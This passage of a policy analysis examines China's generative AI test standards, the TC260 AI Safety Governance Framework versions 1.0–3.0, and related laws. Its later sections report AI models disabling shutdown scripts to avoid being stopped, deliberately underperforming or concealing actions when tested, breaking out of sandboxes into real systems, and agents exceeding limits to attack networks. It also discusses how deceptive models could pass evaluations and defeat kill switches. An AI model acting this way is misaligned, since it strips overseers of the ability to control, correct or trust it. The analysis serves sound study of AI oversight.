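The published test rules are in two documents. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003, is the technical document of early 2024 mentioned above. Its successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), better known as GB/T 45654-2025, is a recommended national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) that took effect on 1 November 2025. Several companies that take the test helped draft these rules. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei worked on both documents, and DeepSeek worked on the second. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security also helped draft both.

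Developers also mark their own assessments. They may hire an outside agency to run the assessment, but Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that practically none had done so. The government also runs its own tests.

Both documents are built around the same 31 risks. (The Interim Measures also came to 31 harms in the count above, but that is a coincidence, since the two lists differ.)

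| Group of risks | Number | Examples | Minimum keywords per risk | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, leaking trade secrets | None | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, reputation or privacy | None | 20 |
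| Content too poor for sensitive services | 2 | Gross errors in medical advice | None | 20 |

The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries and weekly updates. Developers use it to filter training data and check the model's output. The main question bank needs at least 2,000 questions and monthly updates. The developer tests the model on at least 1,000 of these questions, drawn at random, and checks the answers once by hand and once with software. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

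A further test measures refusals with two banks of at least 500 questions each. One bank holds questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks. The other holds questions that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". In a sample of at least 300 questions from each bank, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first kind and no more than 5% of the second, so a chatbot that refuses every question about China fails.

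Training data must also meet numerical thresholds. Developers must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". They must then check the final data: at least 96% of a hand-checked sample of 4,000 or more items must be clean, and at least 98% of a software-checked sample covering at least a tenth of the data.

The 2025 standard kept these numbers but moved many of them. The 90% rule is in the main text, while the question bank sizes, refusal rates and list of risks are in appendices that the Chinese text marks as informative (资料性), meaning they are for reference. The standard dropped a clause telling providers to assess the security of their supply of chips, software and computing power, and it added regular checks for backdoors hidden in a model. It also added "social governance" and "public security" to the list of important uses that need protective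 measures to match the risk. These two additions are the closest either document comes to addressing state users, but the connection is weak because the standard defines a generative AI service as one offered to the public.

In practice, companies face higher demands than these. NetEase, which sells compliance services, has advised clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000 and to show a refusal rate of 97%, because provincial offices often want more than the minimum. A Wall Street Journal report from July 2024, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, put the demand at 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model will decline. About half of those to be declined were about political ideology and criticism of the Party. However, Bit Wise cites an anonymous tech worker in Beijing who argued that companies can hide non-compliant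 training data from regulators. Officials can test a model's answers, but checking its training data is much harder.

### The sentence on long-term risks

TC260-003 mentions frontier risk in one sentence of its general provisions. Providers are to pay close attention to long-term risks and be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. They are also to focus on the risk of people using generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The list was unusually specific for early 2024 and covered both misuse and loss of control.

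No test accompanies the sentence, since it is in Chapter 4 and the assessment covers only Chapters 5 to 8. None of the 31 risks mentions weapons, malware, deception or self-replication. A company could meet every requirement the assessment checks without asking its model about any of these topics.

The sentence was dropped from the draft national standard in May 2024 and is not in the final version either. TC260 may have thought that a standard made up of checkable requirements was the wrong place for a general warning. It was still interested in the subject, since its 2025 Framework includes the advice on weapons data described earlier. But the sentence, like the malware example in the draft Interim Measures, placed almost no burden on companies, and both were removed from the texts that regulators use to judge a product.

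### What a 90% pass mark lets through

Suppose a developer tests its model on 1,000 questions spread evenly over the 31 risks, about 32 per risk. A model that fails every question on one risk and passes all the others gives about 968 acceptable answers and scores 97%. A model that fails every question on three risks still passes with 90.3%, and one that fails every question on four scores 87%, below the 90% pass mark.

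The minimums for each risk do not change this, because they set how many questions the bank must contain, not how many the model must get right. They can even make a gap easier to miss. If a political risk has the minimum 50 questions in a bank of 2,000, a random draw of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model that fails all 25 loses 2.5 percentage points. For a risk in the last three groups, where the minimum is 20 questions, a model that fails every question drawn loses about one point and can still score 99%.

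A bigger bank makes the problem worse unless the developer adds questions on every risk. If a bank has 20,000 questions, the low end of the Wall Street Journal's range, and one risk still has only 20, a draw of 1,000 will contain one of those 20 on average. The chance that it contains none is about 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%.

The refusal test is stricter for the 17 risks it covers. If a draw of 300 questions is spread evenly over them, each risk gets about 18. A model that answers every forbidden question on one risk and refuses all the others then has a refusal rate of 94% and fails. If the developer gives that risk only the minimum 20 questions out of 500, it can still expect the model to pass, with 96%. Officials could still reject a model that does well overall but badly on one subject, and they surely would if the subject were criticism of the Party.

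This kind of test is poorly suited to frontier risks. A developer could include a question about nerve agents under terrorism, national security or harm to health, but the rules do not require one. The test also allows a 10% failure rate, which may be tolerable for biased or inaccurate answers but not for working instructions for a weapon.

The question banks do not measure how much a model actually helps someone trying to build a weapon, or whether it keeps refusing a determined user, and a test for weapons misuse has to measure both. Bit Wise notes that the banks require no red teaming (deliberate attempts to trick a model into misbehaving), although a separate standard on machine learning security covers some attacks of this kind. A model that refuses a blunt question may still answer it when a user presents it as academic research.

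Loss of control is even harder to test for, because asking a chatbot questions cannot show whether an AI agent would copy itself or get around its operator's restrictions. Testers have to give the agent tools and a long task and watch what it does. A model that deceives its testers would probably pass a question-based test, since deceiving them would mean giving acceptable answers.

A good score does show that the developer has working filters, which it could also apply to weapons content. The CAC has access to models before launch and can delay their release, which is more than many governments can do. Bit Wise suggests that such a system could one day become a powerful tool against frontier risks. For that, the CAC would need new questions and specialists who can judge the answers, but probably not a new law. Even then, the system would not cover models that developers keep for internal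 use.

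## The AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 to 3.0

TC260 left long-term risks out of its test standard but discusses them in the AI Safety Governance Framework. The Framework is non-binding guidance, but it covers frontier risk in much more depth than the binding rules on generative AI. TC260 published version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, each time during China's annual Cybersecurity Week.

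A wide group of specialists drafts the Framework under the CAC's guidance. Sheehan and Singer report that the acknowledgements of version 2.0 include Alibaba, Huawei, leading laboratories and universities, and technical bodies close to the government. The official notice for version 3.0, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology support centre among the drafters. The Framework is therefore good evidence of what China's AI policy specialists think and what the CAC is willing to publish, but weaker evidence of what the top leaders think.

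Companies have some reason to follow version 3.0 even without penalties. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told state television that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they oversee a business, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

### How the Framework is built

Each version sets out principles, classifies AI risks, pairs them with technical countermeasures, adds governance measures for the state and industry, and gives practical guidelines. The text within this structure has changed a good deal between versions.

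| Part | Version 1.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Four | Five, including one on preventing loss of control |
| Risk classes | Flaws in the technology; harm from its use | The same two, plus wider effects on society |
| Technical countermeasures | For both classes | For all three classes |
| Governance measures | Ten | Five groups, one of them on regulatory sandboxes |
| Guidelines | By reader: developers, providers, users in key areas, general users | By stage: research, deployment, operation, use |
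| Attachments | A table matching risks to measures | Appendices on grading risks, on agents and on trustworthy AI |

(A regulatory sandbox lets companies try new products under supervision, with room for mistakes. Version 3.0 also uses "sandbox" in the engineer's sense, for a sealed environment in which a model runs during tests.)

Version 2.0 added the fifth principle and the third class of risk. It also reorganised the guidelines around a system's life cycle, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains.

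The parts of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) complement one another. For example, the danger that a chatbot could help someone make a chemical weapon falls under the "real-world risks" of using AI. The technical chapter tells developers to keep weapons data out of training sets. The governance chapter proposes that the authorities grade AI systems and test them according to their grade. The guidelines tell developers to run regular safety tests, and tell the company offering the chatbot to report incidents and to reserve the right to cut off customers who misuse it.

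Much of the framework is about things other than dangerous AI, although its official English title translates *anquan* as "safety", which may lead foreign readers to expect that focus. The risks in version 1.0 include office workers pasting secrets into a chatbot, poorly labelled training data and threats to "ideological security". Because the list is so long, a danger's inclusion is weak evidence that it is a priority. Better evidence comes from how precisely the text describes the danger and what action it recommends.

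### Version 1.0: weapons help and a distant loss of control

Version 1.0 has 26 lettered risks, three of which concern frontier risk: cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The weapons item warns that AI could make it far easier for people without expertise to develop, obtain and use missiles and nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. This is close to what AI companies elsewhere call "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone who could not have managed alone. The same item covers cyber weapons that find and exploit software flaws automatically.

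Loss of control is the last of the 26 risks in version 1.0. It comes under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changing views on employment and fertility. TC260 warns that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, "attempting to seize control from humans". The item's title places this "in the future". Elsewhere, version 1.0 uses "loss of control" to mean the failure of systems such as self-driving cars after misuse or an attack.

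The most ambitious proposal in version 1.0, in its governance chapter, is to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass "a certain threshold", as well as those used in specific industries. The chapter also recommends that these systems have safety protection from design to maintenance. The proposal doesn't mention public-facing services, so it could cover a powerful model that a company keeps for its own use. But TC260 didn't specify the threshold, and the generative AI registration scheme still depends on whether a service can influence public opinion.

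### Version 2.0: open-weight models and a new principle

A year later, the drafters said they had updated the framework because AI had progressed "beyond expectation", according to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025). They were referring to models that reason through problems at length and to small but capable models that anyone can download.

The second point mattered especially in China, whose companies had released many open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and retrain it. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from such models. Version 2.0 warns that a defect in a base model can spread to everything built on it, and that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models.'" Version 1.0 had mentioned the spread of defects,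 but not criminals retraining open models, and its advice on supply chains included making AI technologies available under open-source terms.

Version 2.0 describes two ways an AI system could provide dangerous information about weapons. Developers train models on broad collections of text that may include basic knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up documents before answering. According to version 2.0, extremists or terrorists could use these abilities to learn how to make and use such weapons, which would weaken existing arms controls. This account is more useful to developers than the one in version 1.0 because it separates what a model learned in training from what it can look up.

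The warning about loss of control changed less. In the passage Jiang translates, AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence, gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and end up "vying with humanity for control". Apart from the sudden leap, the list is nearly the same as in 2024, so its reappearance is weak evidence of growing concern.

Version 2.0 gave loss of control more prominence. TC260 added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI that starts with human control. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, ranked the discussion of extreme risks among the most important updates. In a Chinese explainer that Sheehan and Singer quote, Hong wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into "policy considerations", such as weapons of mass destruction developed with AI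 and AI whose behaviour becomes uncontrollable. Hong reads the new principle as a safeguard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival.

Hong's reading is fair, with two qualifications. Version 1.0 already included both of Hong's examples, so version 2.0 changed their rank more than the subject matter. A risk can also enter policy considerations without any ministry having to act on it. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory read version 2.0 similarly, writing that the Framework's core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. The CAC published Wang's commentary on its own website, so it was evidently happy for Chinese readers to understand version 2.0 in this way.

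### Grading by intelligence, application and scale

Version 1.0 suggests grading AI systems without giving much of a method. Version 2.0 grades risks by three factors: how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. SESEC lists the five resulting levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Version 3.0 keeps the three factors and calls for countermeasures to match the grade.

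Including intelligence among the grading criteria improves on the Interim Measures, which require an assessment based on a service's influence over the public, because it can in principle identify a dangerous model with few users. Sheehan and Singer nonetheless find the method rather high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and expect regulators in each sector to adapt it.

A system's rating depends heavily on how those regulators combine the factors. Suppose a company uses a very capable model only to speed up its own AI research. On a made-up scale from 1 to 5, the model might score 5 for intelligence, 2 for application and 1 for scale. A simple customer-service bot with a hundred million users might score 2, 2 and 5.

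| Way of combining the scores | Research model | Customer-service bot |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Highest of the three | 5 | 5 |
| Intelligence alone | 5 | 2 |

Averaging the scores ranks the bot as the greater risk, because the research model has so few users. Using each system's highest score ranks them equally, and the research model comes first only if intelligence is given special weight. A regulator used to thinking about public opinion could easily choose the average. TC260 soon invited organisations to help write a formal grading standard. Its title refers to AI "application", which hints that it will grade uses more than models.

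### Version 3.0: from a future danger to reported behaviour

By September 2026 AI had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, as the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) notes. The preface also discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help create better AI systems, which then speed up the next round. According to the Chinese text, AI has already shown a self-accelerating trend of this kind, and people need to watch vigilantly whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. The summary of Thorbecke's newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) says AI "may" show this trend, but the Chinese wording is firmer because it includes 已 (already).

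AI self-improvement is a different kind of concern from a chatbot misleading the public. It would happen mostly inside AI companies before any release, where the Interim Measures don't apply. The preface to a non-binding document doesn't regulate this work, but it shows that the drafters were thinking about what happens inside AI labs.

The principles have changed too. In version 1.0, TC260 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The same passage in version 3.0 adds risks to human survival and development. Version 3.0's introduction to the principles calls for research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, and omits a sentence from version 1.0 about safeguarding national sovereignty.

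The biggest change concerns AI that resists human control. In version 1.0 this was the 26th risk of 26. In version 3.0 it is the fourth, in the opening list of flaws in models themselves, and the text treats it as something models can do now. To complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safety measures. It may even deceive the people evaluating it, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. (The possibility of AI escaping human control also remains among the wider effects on society.)

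A box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour" gives examples from industry reports:

- Some models refused to stop after a user told them to shut down, and changed or disabled the shutdown script so that they could keep working.
- Others noticed that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Some broke out of their test environments to improve their scores and then hacked into real systems outside.

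The box names no companies, but its last example fits the incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Thorbecke's column covers that incident and a sandbox breach involving Kimi K3. Kimi K3 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, so Chinese officials can't regard such breaches as a purely American problem.

Here, unusually, "controllable" has a clear meaning. According to the box, such behaviour calls into question whether people can control or interrupt a system's operation and whether safety tests are valid, so the word cannot refer to Party control of content or a domestic supply of chips.

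A second box deals with autonomous cyberattacks. Version 1.0 covered cyberattacks that people launch with the help of AI. Version 3.0 also covers an agent that is given a legitimate task, exceeds its limits and forms the intention to attack by itself. In a severe case, this could cause widespread cyber incidents without warning. According to the box, advanced models in research and testing have repeatedly carried out multi-step simulated attacks, broken through the limits of test environments and connected to outside networks. Such cases don't fit well into the usual division between misuse and loss of control, because the person who gave the agent its task may have meant no harm, and the agent can do a lot of damage without wanting power.

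Version 3.0 also mentions the theft of model weights, but this is poor evidence of concern about catastrophe. It lists theft, along with tampering and interrupted computing tasks, among the possible results of flaws in chips and computing networks. It doesn't mention there that a thief could remove a powerful model's safeguards, which is the reason weight theft matters for frontier risk. Version 1.0 had already warned about the theft of a model's parameters, and the harm it named was to intellectual property and business secrets.

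Agents get much more attention. The "Agentic AI risk management framework" is the longest appendix, taking up nine of the 48 pages of the Chinese text. The main text groups agent risks under permissions, planning, tool use and memory. For example, an attacker might plant false information in an agent's memory or hijack its goal halfway through a task. Most of this is ordinary security engineering, but it also matters for frontier risk, because a misbehaving agent can do far less harm if it has few permissions. Wen says the emphasis is new because what agents do online now affects the physical world. Robot risks are listed separately, and "loss of control" in that list can mean only that one machine in a warehouse has malfunctioned.

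### Where the remedies are thin

The descriptions of frontier risk have improved faster than the remedies.

| Risk | Proposed remedy | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | Keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training | 1.0 and 2.0 |
| Help with weapons | Improve the ability to trace what people use AI systems for | 1.0 |
| Criminal use of open-weight models | Strengthen assessment of how security flaws spread from base models | 2.0 |
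| AI outside human control | Emergency controls for AI in government, infrastructure and other key areas | 1.0 |
| AI outside human control | Circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations; humans keep the final decision | 2.0 |
| AI outside human control | Laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response | 3.0 |

Filtering training data is sensible but limited, as version 2.0's own account of the weapons risk shows. A model that looks up documents can use information that was left out of its training data. Developers also can't remove all the relevant science, because a model trained without any chemistry or biology would be useless to students and drug companies. Tracing is limited because a company can monitor what customers do on its servers, but not what someone does with a downloaded copy of the model.

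The guidelines in version 1.0 also don't require developers to test whether a model could help someone make weapons. They instruct developers to define the purpose of their safety tests, build varied test data, try models in sandboxes and write detailed reports, but a developer could do all of this without checking whether its model helps a novice make a pathogen.

Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0's remedy for open-weight models "unsatisfying". It also addresses only half of the problem. Looking for inherited flaws protects a company that builds on someone else's model, but it doesn't stop a criminal from retraining a sound model to ignore its safeguards. Version 3.0 describes the difficulty well, explaining that users can remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms and that the developer can't repair every copy. In the interview reprinted as 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026),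 the presenter says that version 3.0 sets red lines for downloading and using open models. But the framework is non-binding, so it can't enforce them, and people who already plan to break the law are the least likely to respect them.

The 2025 remedies for loss of control look weaker now. A circuit breaker cuts a system off when something goes wrong, and one-click control lets an operator stop it at once. Both are worth having, but the box in version 3.0 describes models that disabled their shutdown scripts, and these remedies would fail in the same way. The switch works only if the model can't access it, and even then it won't stop a copy running on someone else's computer.

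Version 2.0's rule that humans keep the final decision "at critical stages" has a related problem, since somebody has to identify those stages in advance. This is fairly easy for a medical diagnosis or a bank loan, but much harder for an agent that takes thousands of small steps, any of which might take it outside its test environment.

The second box in version 3.0 attributes cyberattacks by agents to weak limits on model behaviour, weak sandbox isolation and inadequate real-time monitoring. These causes give developers something more concrete to work on, because each is an engineering problem that a company can start to fix now.

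Testing is the least finished part of the framework. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. The tests are supposed to change with the technology. But Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre says in the same report that there is still an urgent need for routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. Both work for bodies that helped draft version 3.0. If a model can recognise a test and behave well until it ends, outside verification and spot checks that use similar tests add little. Developers would need to observe models that have no sign they are being tested.

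### Innovation first, and export controls as a safety risk

The priority the Framework gives to development counts against reading it as a document mainly about dangerous AI. Version 1.0 says to "prioritize the innovative development of AI", and version 3.0 calls innovation the 第一要务, the first and most important task. The same passages make preventing risk the "starting point and ultimate goal". Either could be read as the top priority, and the principles don't say which should take precedence if a safety measure would delay an important model.

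The slogan alone is not very informative, because a government seriously worried about AI would also want economic growth and would probably say so. Practice is better evidence, and Sheehan and Singer judge that China gives more weight to development than to risk in practice as well as in rhetoric. This is consistent with CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), which says that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. An official with that view can take loss of control seriously and still see no reason to slow down.

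The framework also treats foreign export controls as an AI safety risk. Version 1.0 says "certain countries" use technology barriers and export restrictions to disrupt the supply of chips, software and tools. Version 3.0 adds services to that list and says those countries exploit technological monopolies. The framework covers this risk in the same chapter as models that deceive their evaluators, and uses the same word, *anquan*, for both.

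A shortage of chips is a security problem for China in an ordinary sense, so a document about *anquan* can reasonably cover it, and doing so doesn't mean the drafters aren't serious about safety. The bigger problem is that the two kinds of *anquan* can require opposite policies. To guard against supply cut-offs, version 1.0 recommends sharing technology under open-source terms and jointly developing chips and software. More open models and more computing power would make China less dependent on foreign suppliers, but would also make powerful AI available to more people who might misuse it, which version 2.0 warns about.

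### Whether the Framework is meant for Chinese or foreign readers

If the Framework is written mainly for foreigners, its warnings about human survival could be an easy way to look responsible. If it is written mainly for Chinese officials and companies, it is more likely to reflect what the drafters believe and what regulators will do next.

Sheehan and Singer argue that the Framework's main audience is domestic. They cite its release at a domestic event and the work that followed. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of the labelling standards were in force by the autumn of 2025. Version 2.0 also calls for regulators in different sectors to adapt its grading method, which is an instruction for the Chinese bureaucracy. Sheehan and Singer think the Framework offers other countries an example to follow but doesn't lay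 the groundwork for any particular international agreement.

The Framework can be read as diplomacy. According to its opening paragraph, version 1.0 is meant to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative and promote consensus among governments and others. Its last governance measure supports a UN institution for AI and a stronger voice for developing countries. All three versions have an official English text. A state newspaper presented version 2.0 to foreigners under the headline "AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management" (Lin, 2025). Version 3.0 promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has backed, as a platform for work on AI safety.

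Hong's comments support both sides. Hong regards the passages on extreme risk as a change in Chinese policy thinking, but also told China Daily readers that version 2.0's measures "demonstrate China's openness and willingness to cooperate in global AI governance". Most of the measures Hong mentioned there concern labeling AI-generated content and detecting deepfakes, rather than weapons or loss of control.

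Different parts of the text seem to be written for different readers. Version 3.0's references to human survival and catastrophic risk are in the principles, near the passage on international cooperation, and any diplomat could quote them. But diplomacy doesn't explain why version 1.0 advises users in key areas, including government departments, to choose strong passwords and turn on multi-factor authentication, or why version 3.0 has nine pages on managing agents. The box on shutdown scripts is also far more detailed than a diplomatic statement needs to be, although its examples could help China suggest that foreign companies have been careless. On the whole, Sheehan and Singer have the better argument, and the technical passages are stronger evidence of real concern than the references to human survival and catastrophic risk.

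There is also a bureaucratic explanation, which fits either audience. The CAC has been slow to issue new binding rules since the Interim Measures, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the agency uses the annual updates to keep its influence over AI policy. If so, it has a good reason to list every risk that experts are discussing, since it can later claim the authority to regulate any risk on the list. That would help explain why the list keeps growing. The warnings may still be sincere, but the CAC could have published much of version 3.0 without the leadership deciding to put frontier risk first.

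## Technical standards and legislation: which concerns became binding

The Framework's warnings don't bind companies until a regulator turns them into duties. Sheehan and Singer compared version 2.0 with the voluntary AI risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, and thought China would probably convert its guidance into binding standards and rules much faster. They were right about the labelling of AI-generated content, but as of December 2026 there seems to be no specific binding rule on help with weapons, dangerous cyber capabilities or loss of control.

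### The plan for AI safety standards

TC260 released a draft "AI Safety Standards System (V1.0)", its plan for carrying out the first Framework, on 26 January 2025, with comments due by 21 February. The draft lists the standards needed and the progress of each.

The plan uses the risk types of Framework 1.0. According to SESEC's summary, three of these concern flaws in the technology's models and algorithms, data, and systems. The other four concern its use and cover networks, the physical world, people's thinking, and ethics. All the frontier risks therefore had a place in the plan, with cyberattacks under networks, help with weapons under the physical world, and loss of control under ethics. But a standard on factory robots would also come under the physical world, and one on discrimination under ethics, so TC260 could write standards for every category without dealing with frontier risk.

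SESEC also counted the standards in the plan:

| Type | Published by January 2025 | In progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard | 0 | 1 |
| Recommended national standard | 12 | 6 |
| Technical document | 1 | 0 |
| Implementation guideline | 3 | 1 |

Only one of the 24 would bind companies by itself. This was almost certainly the labelling standard, which the government issued within weeks.

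The Framework's method for grading risks moved towards a standard even sooner. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard just ten days after it released version 2.0 of the Framework. A grading standard could matter a great deal because regulators need a way to pick out the few models that deserve strict treatment. But a recommended standard would only determine which grade a system falls into, and another rule would have to set out what companies with top-grade systems must do.

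### What has come out since

| Text | Stage and date | Legal force | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling measures, with GB 45438-2025 | In force since 1 September 2025 | Binding rule and mandatory standard | Marking AI-generated content |
| Training data standard | Final version April 2025 | Recommended | Safety of data for generative models |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | In force since 1 November 2025 | Recommended | Tests for public generative AI services |
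| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force since 1 January 2026 | Law | One article on AI |
| Measures on human-like AI | Draft 27 December 2025 | Binding once in force | Companions and emotional dependence |
| Guide to secure AI applications | Draft January 2026 | None by itself | AI in use, across sectors |
| Security of the Model Context Protocol | Planned standard, comments sought March 2026 | Recommended | How agents connect to tools |
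| Ethical security guidelines | Draft April 2026 | None by itself | Ethics of AI applications |
| Agent implementation guidelines | Out by May 2026 | Guidance | AI agents |
| Cyberbullying law | Draft 29 July 2026 | Law once passed | Online abuse, including with AI |
| Road Traffic Safety Law revision | Before the legislature, August 2026 | Law once passed | Includes tests for self-driving cars |
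| Opinions on data rules for AI | Draft 26 November 2026 | Guidance | Supply and lawful use of data |
| Standard on CBRN weapons, dangerous cyber capability or loss of control | None published | None | |

(CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The last row is tentative because CSET had found no public final text of SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, as was also the case with the data annotation standard. The final text could in theory include an instruction for developers to filter out weapons data, but the standard is only a recommended one.

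Labelling of AI-generated content has gone furthest toward becoming binding. Four agencies issued labelling measures in March 2025, and a mandatory standard sets out the technical details. Companies must put a visible or audible mark on AI-generated content where it might mislead people, and a hidden mark in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden mark and warn users about content that appears to be synthetic. Labelling helps against fraud and rumours, but it does little to stop someone from using a model to plan an attack, because that person has no reason to publish the output.

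The CAC's draft on AI companions proposed that providers remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and that a human take over the conversation if a user talks about suicide. Providers would need a security assessment once they had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. As in the Interim Measures, this requirement depends on the size of the audience rather than the model's capabilities.

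Officials have so far dealt with agents through guidance and planned standards. In March 2026 the industry ministry sought comments on plans for 121 industry standards. One of them, according to a headline in National Business Daily (2026), covers the security of the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect a model to outside tools and data. Implementation guidelines for agents were also out by mid-May (techieray, *Ctrl+AI+Reg*, 2026). Neither guidelines nor industry standards normally carry penalties, but a good standard on tool connections would still limit what a misbehaving agent could access.

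TC260's two drafts from early 2026 cover AI in use. Two state-owned banks and data or information centres under the health, education and emergency ministries helped draft the January guide, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026). The April draft is meant for developers and users as well as service providers, according to LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026). Comments were due by 26 April, nine days after the date of the notice, a short period for a subject that includes loss of control in TC260's own scheme.

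The closest measure in the table to a compulsory test of an autonomous system applies to cars. People's Daily's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (2026) describes a draft under which a self-driving car could use the roads only after it was registered and had passed a test of whether it obeys traffic rules. The manufacturer or importer would be responsible for its traffic violations. Chinese lawmakers are evidently willing to require tests before use and hold the maker responsible when a danger is familiar and measurable. There is not yet an equally simple test of whether an AI agent will stay under control.

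The government emphasizes similar risks abroad. In November 2026 the market regulator said that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, 49 of them for particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing. It said China had also worked with other countries on a guideline for the risks of generative AI. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) names two risks, deepfakes and model "poisoning" (corrupting a model, usually through its training data).

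### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

An amendment in force since 1 January 2026 added AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The new Article 20 commits the state to support research on AI theory and algorithms and to build up training data and computing power. It also commits the state to improve ethical norms and to strengthen risk monitoring, risk assessment and *anquan* supervision. The article's second paragraph encourages the use of AI in cyber defence.

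The article assigns all of these tasks to the state. It gives developers no duty to test or report anything, so they can't really violate it. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, still calls it a solid legal basis for trustworthy, reliable and controllable AI in the Legal Daily interview *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026).

Zhi's argument has some merit, since ministries need a basis in higher law to impose new duties on companies. A regulator that wanted to monitor powerful models before release could now cite a national law that mentions AI risk monitoring, which it could not do in 2023. The article makes a binding rule on frontier risk easier to write, but it is only weak evidence that anyone intends to write one, because it promises data and computing power first and a government interested mainly in growth could have written the rest.

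### The AI law that has not arrived

A comprehensive AI law would be the obvious place for a rule covering unreleased models. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) reports that the State Council announced plans to work towards a draft law a few months after ChatGPT's release. It also discusses an expert proposal for the law from scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. They proposed a "negative list" of AI that companies could develop or provide only with a permit, which could have covered models before release.

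The State Council listed the law again in its plan for 2024. In its 2025 plan, it no longer mentioned a draft AI law and promised only to advance legislation for AI's "healthy development". In March 2026 the legislature promised more legislative research in its annual work report, according to Global Times (2026), and one member of its Standing Committee called AI legislation a problem for the whole world. Three days later, the justice minister said the government would speed up its own research, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).

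In a plan published on 11 May, the State Council said it wanted to "accelerate" comprehensive AI legislation, as well as laws on data, computing power, algorithms, cybersecurity and supply-chain security. But the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), published the same day, places AI legislation in a tier below the 15 bills listed for further review and the 19 listed for a first review during the year. For this lower tier, the responsible bodies are to research and draft promptly, and the legislature will schedule a review as circumstances allow.

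The same sentence of the plan also puts a law against cyberbullying in that tier. On 29 July the CAC published a full draft of the cyberbullying law, which covers abuse carried out with AI, according to AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026). The AI law has no official public draft, and its place in the lower tier doesn't explain why, since the cyberbullying law is in the same tier. The comparison doesn't prove that leaders care less about AI, because cyberbullying is a much easier subject and the CAC has policed online speech for years.

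The delay seems to be partly deliberate. In the *Legal Daily* interview, Zhi says China's approach is to write narrow rules for particular problems first and a unified law once conditions are right. Zhi argues that AI's uses differ too much between industries for one law to be precise, and that court cases and local laws can serve as experiments. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state magazine *Outlook*, also describes local AI laws as exploratory steps toward more forward-looking safety regulation.

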